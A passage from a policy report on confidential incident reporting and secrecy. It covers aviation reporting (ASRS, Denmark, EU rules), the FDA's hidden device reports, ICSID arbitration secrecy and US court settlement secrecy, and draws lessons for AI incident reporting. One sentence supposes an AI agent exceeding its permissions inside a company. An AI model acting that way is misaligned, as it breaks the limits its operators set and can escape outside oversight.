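NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is meant to remove the fear of blame that keeps people from reporting. The FAA first tried to collect the reports itself, but many pilots did not trust it because it was also the agency that punished them. Wei and Heim call the arrangement with NASA the "gold standard" for voluntary reporting systems run by a non-regulator, and they attribute much of the trust in it to NASA's having no role in regulating airlines.

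A pilot who has climbed to the wrong altitude, for example, writes their name and contact details on a detachable strip of the form. NASA's analysts may phone the pilot to ask what happened. They then return the strip, stamped with the date. If the FAA later discovers the error some other way, the pilot can use the strip to prove they reported it.

The strip protects the pilot from a fine or a licence suspension only under certain conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and not shown that the pilot was unfit to fly. The pilot must have sent the report within ten days, and the FAA must not have found them in violation of its rules in the previous five years. Even then, the FAA can record the new violation. It may not use the report as evidence unless the report concerns an accident or a crime.

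NASA puts many of the de-identified reports in its public database. If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it, such as the airport or the manufacturer. It also publishes a monthly bulletin, *Callback*, in which pilots can read colleagues' accounts of their own mistakes.

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early years and more than 8,000 a month by the late 2010s. The promise of confidentiality can explain only part of that growth, because people also fly more than they did in the 1970s, pilots can now report online, and airlines' own safety programmes forward reports to NASA. NASA warns that report counts do not measure how often a problem occurs, because people choose whether to report it.

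The FRA, the federal railway regulator, has tried a similar scheme for "close calls" on American railways. It reported good results from this and other pilot programmes, but said they were limited in scope.

### Denmark's law and the European rules

Denmark is a clearer comparison because its rules changed on a known date. Air traffic controllers there used to report very little because they could be punished for what they disclosed. In 2001 the Danish parliament passed a law that required aviation staff to report incidents and protected them from prosecution and discipline if they did so within 72 hours. The protection did not cover accidents, sabotage or negligence caused by alcohol or drugs. Parliament also made it an offence for officials to breach the confidentiality of the reports. Danish air traffic control received 15 reports in the year before the law, and controllers sent 980 in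 the first year after it.

The Danish law combined a duty to report, freedom from punishment and secrecy, so we cannot tell from the figures how much of the increase in reports each one caused. If secrecy alone had caused the whole increase, a published report would have to be worth 65 times as much as a confidential one for openness to do equally well. Controllers may have cared mainly about prosecution, in which case a law that granted immunity and published the reports without names might have done as well. The additional reports probably also covered many minor events that nobody had bothered to write up before, and more reports do not necessarily mean that flying became safer.

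The European Union later adopted a similar approach in Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015. Pilots, controllers, engineers and other aviation staff must report listed types of occurrence within 72 hours, usually to their employer. The employer then has another 72 hours to inform the national authority. If the employer finds a safety risk, it must send a preliminary analysis within 30 days and should normally send the final results within three months. Staff can report anything else voluntarily.

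National authorities may not enter names or addresses in their databases. They send the records to a central European repository, from which airlines, manufacturers and others with a safety interest can request information. The regulation forbids authorities from using the reports to assign blame or liability. States may not bring proceedings over an unintended breach of the rules that they learned of only through a report, and employers may not penalise staff for reporting. Neither protection covers wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. The authorities publish safety reviews at least once a year, but outsiders generally cannot read the individual reports, which makes the European system more closed than NASA's in that respect.

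Regulators can obtain more reports through surveillance as well as through secrecy. Haunschild and Sullivan mention that American airlines reported incidents inconsistently until 1984, when the FAA introduced a computerised surveillance system. Reported incidents then rose substantially. An airline has less reason to hide an event if the regulator is likely to find out anyway.

### Medical device failures outside the public database

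The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ran a confidential system with much worse results. Manufacturers of medical devices must tell the FDA when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so. These reports normally go into a public database that doctors and researchers use. From the late 1990s, under a program called Alternative Summary Reporting, the FDA let makers of about 100 types of device send periodic summaries of problems that it considered well understood. The FDA wanted to save both sides paperwork and give its staff more time for new problems, but the summaries did not appear in the public database.

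In March 2019 Kaiser Health News, a non-profit news service, revealed that manufacturers had reported at least 1.1 million incidents in this way since 2016. For 2016, the public database showed fewer than 100 problems with surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue, while the FDA received nearly 10,000 reports of stapler malfunctions through the closed channel. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, had searched the public database after a stapler jammed during an operation and had found little to suggest a wider problem.

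The FDA ended the programme and in June 2019 opened the old files, which contained about 5.7 million reports going back to 1999. It also published its own count for staplers, which showed more than 41,000 reports between January 2011 and March 2018, including 366 reports of deaths. In 2021 it began requiring manufacturers to get its clearance before selling a new model of stapler for use inside the body.

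A report does not prove that the device caused the injury, and surgeons use staplers in a very large number of operations, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the reports alone. Still, a surgeon would have had reason to ask questions after seeing 10,000 reports, but not after seeing fewer than 100.

The FDA gained little from the secrecy. Pilots report to NASA voluntarily, so NASA has to offer them something in return. Device manufacturers were legally required to report, so the FDA could have published their summaries without losing its right to receive them. NASA also removes the names and publishes what went wrong, whereas the FDA withheld the summaries altogether. Legislators considering confidential reporting for AI companies should therefore ask what confidentiality would obtain that a legal duty to report would not.

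### Reporting systems in nine industries

Wei and Heim compared reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Where the law requires companies to report, they usually report to the regulator. Bodies with no power to punish generally run the systems meant for learning, and they may get more candid reports. A regulator may also prefer not to hear about some failures, because a long list of incidents could make it look bad.

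These industries seldom rely on a single reporting channel. The FAA maintains at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation staff, as Wei and Heim note in the longer version of their paper. Sources of information about pesticide injuries include farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres. Eight of the nine industries have reporting systems beyond independent databases. AI incident reporting has relied heavily on such databases, and most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society rather than the companies whose systems failed.

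The comparison is more useful for cataloguing designs than for testing them. Wei and Heim chose industries with well-established reporting systems, so they had no comparison group without one. They also classified the systems by their rules and did not measure how many accidents each one prevented. Many of the industries separate learning from punishment, which suggests that the separation is practical, but they could all have copied it from aviation.

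### What aviation has that AI lacks

Several people have proposed an AI version of NASA's system, but confidential reporting in aviation depends on other arrangements that an AI version would not automatically have. A crashed airliner is hard to hide because it leaves wreckage, radar tracks and flight recorders, and relatives will ask what happened. Even for lesser events, someone outside the airline often has a record. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that the FAA's systems captured 91 per cent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. One system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports and added details to another 7 per cent that also came from other sources.

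Comparing overlapping sources helps to estimate how many incidents went unreported. Suppose pilots report 80 bird strikes and airport staff independently report 50, of which 40 are also on the pilots' list (invented figures). The pilots therefore reported 80 per cent of the strikes that airport staff recorded. If they reported the same share of all strikes, their 80 reports represent about 100 strikes in total. When an AI agent exceeds its permissions inside a company, the company's own logs may be the only list. In that case, a regulator that receives ten confidential reports from the company cannot estimate how many incidents occurred.

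Aviation also has a public investigator, the NTSB, which cannot fine anyone or change the rules. It lets outside experts and the companies involved take part in its investigations. Wei and Heim say this makes companies more willing to cooperate, since they gain access to the findings. The NTSB then publishes its conclusions about the causes. AI developers mostly investigate their own incidents or choose the outsiders who do. If such a developer could satisfy its duties with a confidential report, there might be no public account of even a fatal failure.

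The promise of immunity would also matter less to AI engineers. Pilots and controllers hold licences that the FAA can suspend, so they have a strong reason to want the dated strip from NASA. AI engineers have no such licence and are more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit for breaking a non-disclosure agreement. A regulator's promise not to punish them wouldn't protect them from either.

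## Investor-state arbitration before and after its transparency reforms

When a foreign investor sues a government before private arbitrators, the public usually learns that there is a dispute but may never learn how it ended. The World Bank's International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID) publishes the names of the parties when it registers a claim, but for most of its history either side could keep the outcome secret. Researchers can therefore count the secret outcomes, which is impossible for AI incidents that companies never report. They can also compare earlier cases with later ones, because governments have been trying to make the system more transparent since 2001.

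### How the procedure works

Investors once had to rely on their own governments to pursue a claim against a foreign state. Moneke recounts in *The Quest for Transparency in Investor-State Arbitration* (2020) that influential investors sometimes persuaded their governments to anchor warships off the other country's coast until it paid. In 1965, governments agreed to create ICSID so that investors could bring claims themselves, hoping this would encourage investment in developing countries.

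Most claims now rely on an investment treaty, in which countries promise to treat each other's investors fairly and to compensate them for expropriation. An investor who thinks a government has broken such a promise files a request with ICSID. Each side usually picks one arbitrator, and they agree on a third. The sides exchange written arguments, and the arbitrators hold hearings and then issue a binding award. ICSID's staff administer the case but do not decide it. Member countries must enforce the award, and their courts cannot review it.

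Many of these disputes concern public policy. Philip Morris, for example, challenged restrictions on cigarette marketing in Australia and Uruguay, and a Swedish energy company demanded compensation when Germany turned against nuclear power after the Fukushima disaster. ICSID had registered 1,118 cases by the end of June 2026, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

An outcome can stay secret in two main ways. Under its founding convention, ICSID may not publish an award without both parties' consent, so either party can block publication unless the treaty behind the claim requires it. Hafner-Burton, Steinert-Threlkeld and Victor (2016), in *Predictability Versus Flexibility*, report that the parties typically decide whether to consent at their first meeting with the arbitrators, before anyone knows who will win. The parties can also settle or drop the case before the arbitrators finish,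 in which case ICSID records that the case has ended but not on what terms.

### Five reforms

Disputes over environmental rules led to the first reform. In the late 1990s, investors used the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) to claim compensation for Mexico's refusal to permit a hazardous waste site and for Canada's ban on trade in a fuel additive. Canada settled the additive case for $13 million. Campaigners objected that secret tribunals were overriding elected governments. In July 2001, Canada, Mexico and the United States declared that nothing in NAFTA imposed a general duty of confidentiality, so they were free to publish most case documents.

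In 2006, ICSID changed its rules so that outsiders could attend hearings if neither side objected. It also committed to promptly publishing excerpts of the arbitrators' legal reasoning, even when the parties withheld the full award. An excerpt can show a lawyer how the arbitrators read a treaty clause, but it may not show what happened or how much the government had to pay.

UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, has arbitration rules that are the main alternative to ICSID's. Its Transparency Rules, in force since April 2014, provide for open hearings and the publication of a wide range of documents. They apply automatically only to cases brought under both UNCITRAL's arbitration rules and a treaty signed in or after that month. Countries had already signed thousands of treaties by then, so UNCITRAL drafted the Mauritius Convention, which countries can join to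 extend the Transparency Rules to their older treaties. The convention needed only three ratifications to come into force, and did so in 2017 after Mauritius, Canada and Switzerland ratified it.

Moneke doubts that either instrument will achieve much, because governments can exclude the Transparency Rules when they negotiate a treaty and can exempt particular treaties when they join the convention.

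ICSID's latest reform took effect in July 2022. Removing the consent requirement from its convention would have needed the agreement of every member country, but two thirds of them could change its rules, so the members used the rules to change what counts as consent. ICSID now presumes that a party consents to publication of the award unless the party objects in writing within 60 days. This should help when neither side cares much about secrecy and neither would have bothered to give permission, but a party that does care can still prevent publication by objecting.

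None of the five reforms requires the parties to publish the terms of a settlement.

### Secrecy up to 2012

The best statistics on secrecy at ICSID come from two papers that share a dataset. The first, published in 2016, found no official public outcome for two fifths of the 246 cases that ended between 1972 and early 2012. *Against Secrecy*, published a year later by Hafner-Burton and colleagues, attributed about three quarters of the secret outcomes to settlement and most of the rest to a party's refusal to let ICSID publish the award. The 2016 paper puts the share due to settlement at 64 per cent. On either figure, most secret outcomes came from settlements and would have stayed secret even if ICSID had published every award.

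Hafner-Burton and colleagues then looked for factors associated with secrecy. They counted each investor in a case separately, which gave them 339 observations with complete data, and used a logistic regression. This method estimates how the odds of an outcome change with one factor when the others stay the same. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a 50 per cent chance means odds of 1 and a 20 per cent chance means odds of 0.25. The formula is

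*ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …*,

where p is the probability of a secret outcome, each x is a factor such as the type of investment, and each b is the estimated strength of that factor. If a factor goes up by one unit, the odds are multiplied by e to the power of b.

The researchers represented all the reforms by a single factor, the number of years since 2001. Its coefficient was 0.209, which means the odds of secrecy were about 23 per cent higher with each later year (e^0.209 ≈ 1.23). If a case had a 35 per cent chance of a secret outcome, an otherwise identical case a year later would have had about a 40 per cent chance. The table converts the main coefficients in this way.

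| Factor | Odds of a secret outcome multiplied by | Odds of a settlement multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| One year later, from 2001 onwards | 1.23 | 1.10 (may be chance) |
| One more past case that the state publicly lost | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| One more past public case, won or lost | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Long-lived investment, such as a mine or a railway | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| One more case filed by the same investor | 1.5 | 1.8 |
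| Separate ICSID procedure for disputes that involve a non-member country | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The model's predicted probability of a secret outcome also rises over time. It was about 35 per cent for cases from 1995 onwards and about 50 per cent for cases after 2005, although ICSID and several governments had been promoting openness in the meantime.

States that had lost in public were especially likely to have secret outcomes later. The predicted probability of a secret outcome was less than one in five for a state with no public losses, about half for a state with two, and close to certainty for a state with four or more. Hafner-Burton and colleagues think governments fear another public loss because it might deter investors.

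These predictions exaggerate how much the odds of secrecy rise as a real state's losses accumulate. The researchers varied the number of losses but kept the number of past public cases at its average, 1.6, even though a state with four public losses must have had at least four public cases. The table shows that past public cases went with less secrecy, which offsets part of the effect of the losses. The two effects together multiply the odds by about 1.5 (3.4 × 0.44) rather than 3.4. The predictions for states with no losses and with two are more useful, as a rough comparison of states that won their few public cases with states that lost them.

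Secrecy was also more likely for investments such as power plants and gas pipelines. These operate for decades, and keeping them profitable may require a tax concession or a higher tariff that neither the company nor the government wants voters to know about. Investors who sued often were more secretive too, with a predicted probability of secrecy of about a quarter for an investor with a single case and more than half for one with at least four. The researchers suggest that frequent litigants file claims to show governments that they are willing to fight, and then settle the weak ones quietly.

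### Why the figures do not show that reform backfired

Wolters Kluwer's *The Social Cost of Secrecy in International Investment Arbitration*, a short summary of the 2017 paper by one of its authors, says that ICSID's 2006 reform "preceded a noticeable rise in the probability of secret arbitration". The paper itself says that the reforms might have backfired, or that ICSID might have been responding to a growth in secrecy that was already under way, so it does not claim that the reform made parties more secretive.

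The regression cannot separate these explanations because its reform factor is only a count of years. The factor would also reflect any other change after 2001 that the model leaves out, such as a change in the advice law firms gave their clients. To measure a reform's effect, researchers would need to compare cases it covered with similar cases from the same years that it did not cover.

The definition of secrecy also hides the main benefit of the 2006 reform. If ICSID published only excerpts of an award, the researchers counted the outcome as secret. The data therefore don't distinguish cases in which the public could read the arbitrators' legal reasoning from cases in which it could read nothing.

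The data cover only cases that had ended by April 2012, which may have made recent cases look more secret than they were. A case filed in 2009 could be included only if it ended within about three years, which favours cases that settled early over those that reached an award. This is unlikely to explain the whole increase in secrecy, since the link between later years and settlement was weak.

The 2001 reform may even have reduced secrecy. Secrecy was far less common under ICSID's separate procedure for disputes that involve a non-member country. Hafner-Burton and colleagues had expected this, because the winner of such a case may have to ask a national court to enforce the award, and the court's ruling may be public. But NAFTA cases at ICSID also used this procedure, because Canada and Mexico were not members at the time. Some of the openness may therefore have come from the three NAFTA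 governments' decision to publish documents, in which case the model's estimate of the procedure's effect includes part of the reform's effect.

The data also end too early to test the Transparency Rules, the Mauritius Convention or ICSID's 2022 rules. They do show that reformers could not rely on secrecy to decline on its own while parties remained free to choose it.

### Did the parties turn to settlement?

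If awards become harder to hide, a party that wants secrecy could settle instead. A law requiring AI companies to publish the findings of formal investigations might similarly encourage them to pay off complainants before an investigation began.

*Against Secrecy* provides little evidence that this happened at ICSID. The odds of settlement were about 10 per cent higher with each later year, but the margin of error runs from a 2 per cent fall to a 24 per cent rise, so the link is not statistically significant but could still be substantial. Among secret outcomes alone, later cases were no more likely than earlier ones to end in a settlement rather than a withheld award. This suggests that both forms of secrecy grew, although the comparison is based on only 132 observations.

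The long-term figures do not show a move to settlement either. About 32 per cent of the observations up to 2012 ended in settlement, defined broadly to include some cases the investor dropped. Across ICSID's whole history, parties have settled or discontinued 34 per cent of arbitrations, according to HSF Kramer's *ICSID caseload statistics key trends and insights* (2025). The two sources count differently, but a large shift to settlement after 2012 would probably have raised the overall share by more than two percentage points.

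The share of concluded arbitrations that the parties settled or discontinued rose from 21 per cent in fiscal year 2025, which ended in June, to 37 per cent in fiscal 2026. DWF's *Energy construction and investment arbitration insights from the 2026 ICSID statistics* describes this as the reversal of a steady decline. Someone looking for harm from the 2022 rules could interpret the rise as parties ending cases early to avoid publication.

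The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) reported that the 21 per cent in fiscal 2025 represents 11 of 53 arbitrations. With a similar total in 2026, the increase would be only eight or nine cases. If the underlying rate stayed at 34 per cent, the rate in a year with 53 cases would still vary by chance between about 21 and 47 per cent in 19 years out of 20. Fiscal 2025 was therefore the unusual year, and 2026 was close to normal. HSF Kramer also warned that the change might be statistical variation.

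The share also depends on the dates chosen. For the calendar year 2025, which covers half of each fiscal year, ICSID reported 33 per cent and called it consistent with the long-term trend. Only half of those cases ended at the request of both parties. The others may include claims that an investor abandoned or stopped paying for, so the category overstates the number of negotiated settlements.

ICSID encourages parties to reach agreement, and its *Reaching Further, Working Closer* describes 50 events to promote mediation, including training sessions for government officials. Mediation can save both sides years of legal fees. But if mediation succeeds, more disputes will end in agreements that the transparency rules do not require anyone to publish.

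### The first years of the 2022 rules

The effects of the presumption of consent will take time to appear, because arbitrations last for years. The new rules generally apply if the second party consented to arbitration in July 2022 or later. A government usually consents in the treaty itself, but the investor often does so only when filing the claim, so a new case under an old treaty can come under the new rules. In a case against Qatar, the investor argued that an earlier letter counted as consent, which would have put the case under the old rules. The arbitrators found the letter too ambiguous and applied the new ones.

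A year after the rules took effect, ICSID had 33 cases under them, and the arbitrators had held a first session in only two. At that stage, ICSID's staff now give the parties a draft order that covers publication of their written arguments, the transcripts and the award. The parties can change any of its provisions to suit their case.

ICSID's annual report for fiscal 2025 was the first to include statistics on how the new rules were being applied. In its announcement of the report, ICSID (2025) said that parties in 7 per cent of new cases had disclosed outside funding for their legal costs, and that arbitrators had decided four requests for a party to guarantee the other side's costs. The announcement did not include the share of awards published or how often a party had objected. HSF Kramer's summary of the 2026 statistics gives a newer figure for outside funding, 12 per cent, but also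 none for publication. Judging the reform would require ICSID to report how many awards the parties could have withheld and how many they did, and to compare these figures with those for cases under the old rules.

Documents can also appear too late to be much use. Law360's *U.S. Investors Claim $102M Over Blocked Honduras Housing* reports that ICSID published a notice of arbitration more than three years after two American investors filed it. They sought compensation from Honduras for blocking their plan to build thousands of low-income homes. Hondurans who wanted to influence their government's handling of the claim would have needed the document much earlier.

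### The case for confidential outcomes

Loukas Mistelis, a professor of arbitration law, rejected the idea that investor-state arbitration should be as open as a court. Critics quote him in the Wolters Kluwer article as arguing that such openness "would not benefit the arbitration process or the disputing parties". That may be true, but taxpayers who fund the compensation and people who live near a disputed mine also have an interest in the outcome. They resemble the outsiders in Fiss's objection to court settlements.

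Moneke, who favours more openness, acknowledges that companies want to keep business plans and financial results confidential, and that governments may need to protect security interests. Philip Morris opposed releasing its legal submissions in the tobacco cases because it wanted to avoid what it called a "trial by media". Protecting business plans or security information can justify blacking out particular passages, but a company's wish to avoid bad publicity is a much weaker reason for keeping a dispute about public health law secret.

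The 2016 paper makes a stronger case for confidentiality, although it also raises concerns about the drawbacks. People who negotiate in public tend to take extreme positions to impress their supporters, and secrecy may allow compromises that publicity would prevent. For example, a government might agree to raise electricity prices so that a foreign company keeps a power station running. Without a deal, the country could lose the power station, but voters who knew the terms might force the government to refuse.

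One case study in *Against Secrecy* seems to support this argument, but the settlement it describes was made public. Impregilo, an Italian construction company, won about $21 million from Argentina in 2011 over a water concession. It had also filed a claim over a highway in the province of Córdoba, which it settled. Argentina's water utility later gave the company a $473 million contract for work to clean up a polluted river basin. Hafner-Burton and colleagues think the quiet settlement helped preserve the relationship, although neither side has confirmed a connection. Because the province published the settlement agreement in its official legislation, the case is not good evidence that the deal needed secrecy.

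In another of the cases, a leak seems to have done little damage. Chevron challenged a 4 per cent fee that Bangladesh's state gas company charged for the use of its pipelines. In 2010 the arbitrators ruled for Bangladesh, and local newspapers soon had the result, although the parties never agreed to publish the award. The decision was worth an estimated $400 million, and other energy companies that depended on state pipelines had good reason to want to know the outcome. Chevron still announced $500 million of new investment in Bangladesh two years later. The leak might have caused more political trouble if the government had lost.

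Siemens, the German engineering company, had a different reason to prefer secrecy. In 2007 it won $217 million from Argentina over a cancelled identity card contract and at first kept the award secret. German and American investigators then discovered that Siemens had paid bribes around the world, including to obtain that contract. The company paid nearly $1.6 billion in penalties and gave up the award. Hafner-Burton and colleagues argue that secrecy helped Siemens hide the corruption. Publishing the award might not have exposed the bribes by itself, since nobody had raised them in the arbitration, but it would have alerted journalists and prosecutors to a large payment worth examining.

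This evidence cannot show how much secrecy is desirable. Verity Winship, who reviewed the 2016 paper for the law journal Jotwell, pointed out that it explains how confidentiality benefits governments and some investors, but not whether their interests should count for more than the public's.

Hafner-Burton and colleagues propose letting parties settle but requiring them to disclose facts including the government measure in dispute, any preliminary rulings, the reasons for the settlement, the sums paid, the lawyers' fees and the name of any outside funder. The parties could still keep sensitive business information secret. Members of the World Trade Organization must already report the agreements that end their trade disputes. A similar rule for AI injury claims would reveal which product was involved and why the company settled, without publishing the victim's medical records.

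### Did published cases teach anyone?

Arbitrators and lawyers use the awards they can read. Earlier awards do not bind later arbitrators, but *Against Secrecy* describes how arbitrators tend to decide similar cases in similar ways, so a series of awards can work much like precedent. A company's lawyers can also use past awards to judge whether a claim is likely to succeed.

Publication also lets outsiders notice when arbitrators contradict each other. In September 2001, two tribunals decided claims about the same Czech television station within ten days of each other. One held the Czech Republic liable and later ordered it to pay compensation, while the other awarded the investor nothing. Critics of investor-state arbitration have cited the decisions ever since as proof that its results are inconsistent, which they could not have done if both outcomes had been secret.

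Lessons drawn from published cases may be wrong if those cases are unrepresentative. Suppose ten investors bring claims under the same treaty clause, and five would win and five would lose. If four of the investors who would lose settle instead, the arbitrators decide six cases and investors win five of them. A government lawyer who reads those awards will think investors win 83 per cent of such claims, when they would have won 50 per cent if all ten had been decided. Hafner-Burton and colleagues suspect that frequent litigants try to shape the record in this way, but they do not show that anyone has succeeded. An investor also cannot make ICSID publish a favourable award if the government objects.

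Some governments have changed their treaties in response to problems with earlier ones. Arbitrators had interpreted the promise of "fair and equitable treatment" very broadly. Moneke cites a 2016 treaty between Morocco and Nigeria, which limits the promise to the minimum that customary international law requires, as an example of newer, more precise drafting. It is hard to say whose cases the negotiators had learned from, but Morocco had experience of its own as the defendant in the first case ICSID registered.

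Governments seem to learn more from being sued than from reading about other governments' cases. Poulsen and Aisbett (2013), in *When the Claim Hits*, found that developing countries often ignored the risks of investment treaties until an investor brought a claim against them. The paper compares this to how individuals neglect rare but serious dangers when they cannot recall a vivid example. ICSID publicly listed many of the claims against other countries, so officials could have known about them. Secrecy may still have contributed, since a list of pending claims is less alarming than an award that orders a government to pay hundreds of millions of dollars. But the finding suggests that published AI incident reports would have limited effect unless someone at each company had the job of reading and acting on them.

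Most people will never read an arbitration award, so what they learn depends on journalists. Brutger and Strezhnev (2022), in *International Investment Disputes, Media Coverage, and Backlash Against International Law*, found that American and Canadian newspapers paid more attention to claims against their own governments than to claims that their own companies brought abroad. Readers would therefore hear less about the companies that benefited from the system and see it mainly as a threat to their country. Stop ISDS, which campaigns against the system, still calls it "secretive" in *ISDS Days of Action* (2026), after 25 years of reform.

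Public lists of investment disputes let researchers see which cases newspapers left out, although publishing more awards would not make newspapers' selection more balanced. Researchers cannot make the same check for AI incidents because nobody has a comparable list.

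## How common court secrecy is and what laws against it changed

American courts keep a docket for each lawsuit, which lists the documents filed and the judge's orders. Researchers can search dockets to count how often some kinds of secrecy occur and to compare lawsuits before and after a state restricts secrecy. Several states have restricted it since 1990. Opponents warned that defendants would stop settling if they could no longer pay plaintiffs to stay silent.

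### What court files show

The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, searched 288,846 civil cases and found 1,270 with settlement agreements that a judge had sealed, or about one case in 227 (Reagan, Wheatman and colleagues, *Sealed Settlement Agreements in Federal District Court*, 2004). In 97 per cent of those 1,270 cases, the public could still read the complaint, which sets out the plaintiff's accusations. Personal injury cases made up 30 per cent of the sealed settlements (*Sealed Settlements Relatively Rare in Federal Court*, 2004). Sealing was most common after a death or serious disability, and the open documents "almost never" gave a reason for it (*Not keeping a secret*, ABA Journal, 2004).

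A complaint contains only allegations. The evidence that might prove them, such as test results or engineers' emails, is usually handed over in discovery, where protective orders limit who can see it. A team at Stanford used machine learning to examine 2.2 million federal cases filed between 2005 and 2012. Judges granted 95 to 97 per cent of the requests for protective orders that both sides had agreed on, according to Stanford Law School's *The Litigation Transparency Project*. The team also read 300 of the orders, and in more than three quarters of them the judge had made no substantial change to what the parties wanted.

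The high approval rate for those orders suggests that the good-cause requirement has little effect when nobody objects. The defendant wants secrecy and the plaintiff wants the documents quickly, so neither has much reason to argue for the public's interest in reading them. Some of the orders protected real trade secrets or medical records, however, so the rate does not show that judges were wrong to grant them.

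Judges also gave no reason in 85 per cent of the cases where they kept health and safety information under seal, according to a Reuters investigation described in Hong's *Court Secrecy in Drug Product Liability Cases*. Most states require judges to weigh a request for secrecy against the public interest, but without a written reason, an outsider cannot tell whether a judge did so.

### Why the counts differ so much

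The sealed-settlement study measured something different from the other two, which is why they seem to describe different court systems. The figure of one in 227 is a share of all civil cases, and it includes only settlements filed with the court. Parties rarely file them. They usually sign a private contract and tell the court that the plaintiff is dropping the case, so the docket does not mention a settlement. The advantage of filing is that the judge can enforce the agreement without a new lawsuit. Otherwise, judges see settlements mainly when they have to approve them, as in class actions and claims on behalf of children.

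Nobody has counted the private agreements, but Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues collected estimates from people who handle them in *Shedding Light on Secret Settlements*. A federal magistrate judge estimated that 85 to 90 per cent of employment discrimination settlements were confidential, and an employment lawyer said that at least 90 per cent of his own were. These are recollections from one area of law, but they show how many secret settlements a search of court files could miss. If 600 of 1,000 lawsuits settled (an invented figure) and 85 per cent of those settlements were confidential, there would be 510 secret settlements, and a search for sealed agreements would find about four.

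A 2018 Maryland law lets the state count sexual harassment settlements while leaving them confidential. Employers with at least 50 staff must tell the state how many sexual harassment claims they have settled, how many of the settlements included a non-disclosure clause, and how often in the past ten years they have paid to settle allegations against the same employee. Under an equivalent rule for AI developers, a regulator could learn that a company had settled 40 injury claims about one product, even if every settlement remained confidential.

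### Rules against secret settlements

The earliest successful reforms dealt with dangers to the public. In 1990 the Texas Supreme Court voted four to three for a rule that presumes public access to settlements, even those never filed in court, that have a "probable adverse effect upon the general public health or safety". The same year, Florida passed the Sunshine in Litigation Act, which voids any part of a contract that conceals a public hazard or information people could use to protect themselves from one.

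Both rules also cover private contracts that do not appear in court files. But to challenge such a contract, someone has to know it exists and suspect what it hides. A Florida Senate committee reviewed the state's law about two decades later and found that people seldom invoked it, and rarely against private settlements. Arkansas, Washington and Louisiana followed with their own laws in the 1990s. Congress has considered a federal version many times but has never passed one.

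In 2002 the federal judges in South Carolina unanimously banned the sealing of any settlement filed with their court. Arthur Miller, a Harvard professor who had defended court secrecy, said the judges "have not evaluated the costs of what they are proposing". The ban may have done little harm, because parties can avoid it by not filing their settlement.

There is little evidence on how these rules affected settlement, and nobody has reliable settlement rates from before and after the rules most relevant to dangerous products. Two papers from the early 2000s found no sign that Florida's law had discouraged settlement, but they relied on the number of injury lawsuits filed before and after the law, with no comparison group. One came from an association of plaintiffs' lawyers. Engstrom and colleagues' review of earlier research lists no study of the Texas or South Carolina rules.

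States passed a new wave of laws after 2017, when the #MeToo movement drew attention to the film producer Harvey Weinstein and other powerful men who had paid victims of sexual abuse to keep quiet. By August 2024, sixteen states had restricted secrecy in settlements of such claims, and many of the laws also covered discrimination at work. All the laws let the parties hide the amount paid and protect the victim's identity.

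The laws differ greatly in strength. California, Hawaii, Nevada and New Jersey make the secrecy clause unenforceable. New York allows it if the complainant prefers confidentiality, but an employer can refuse to settle until the complainant claims to prefer it. Arizona, Louisiana and Tennessee restrict secrecy only where a government body is a party.

### Lawsuits in Los Angeles after the STAND Act

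Under California's Stand Together Against Non-Disclosure (STAND) Act of 2018, settlements signed from January 2019 onwards cannot stop anyone from disclosing the facts of a sexual harassment, sexual assault or sex discrimination claim. The Act applies only once somebody has filed the claim in court or with a government agency, so the parties can still agree to secrecy before that.

Business groups predicted that the Act would fill the courts with cases that would otherwise have settled. Some prominent lawyers for victims also opposed such laws, arguing that victims would lose bargaining power, or would not come forward if they could not be sure of privacy.

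To test these predictions, Engstrom and colleagues collected 262,553 civil cases filed in Los Angeles County between January 2018 and July 2022. They used software to classify each case from the first page of the complaint, and identified 4,483 cases with claims of the kind the Act covers. They compared these with two other groups. The first was 11,600 cases about discrimination or harassment on other grounds, such as race or age. California did not restrict secrecy in those cases until 2022, under the Silenced No More Act. The second was 14,265 other employment cases, such as wage disputes.

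The method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the Act the covered cases would have changed by as much as the comparison cases did:

*effect = (covered cases after − covered cases before) − (comparison cases after − comparison cases before)*.

For example, the share of covered cases that lasted at least 18 months was 7.6 percentage points higher for those filed in 2019 than for those filed in 2018. The share also rose by 7.2 points among the other discrimination cases, so the estimated effect of the Act is the difference, about half a point.

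| Outcome for covered cases | Filed in 2018 | Filed in 2019 | Change relative to other discrimination cases | Change relative to other employment cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases filed per month | about 90 | about 86 | −8% (may be chance) | −12% (borderline) |
| Share lasting at least 18 months | 40.4% | 48.0% | +0.5 points (may be chance) | +5.4 points |
| Docket entries in the first 18 months | 43.5 | 33.5 | −1.8 (may be chance) | −1.9 (may be chance) |

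The Act clearly did not cause a large increase in lawsuits, and a moderate fall is quite possible. Measured against the other discrimination cases, the change in filings has a margin of error that runs from a fall of about 21 per cent to a rise of about 8 per cent. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that #MeToo may have led some people to sue in 2018 instead of waiting until 2019, which would have produced a fall even if the Act had no effect.

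Another possibility is that more parties settled just before filing, while they could still agree to secrecy. Scott Moss predicted this in 2007. If it happened, the Act made those disputes more secret, because the public lost access to the complaint as well as the settlement. The study's data could not show whether it did, because a dispute that never reaches court has no docket. A law on AI injury claims would create the same incentive if its limits on secrecy began only when the victim sued.

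The researchers had only six months of data on the Silenced No More Act. Filings fell by 2 per cent relative to cases the STAND Act already covered. Relative to other employment cases, the figures in their table imply a rise of about 9 per cent, although their chart and summary present it as a fall. Neither result is distinguishable from chance.

### Did defendants keep settling?

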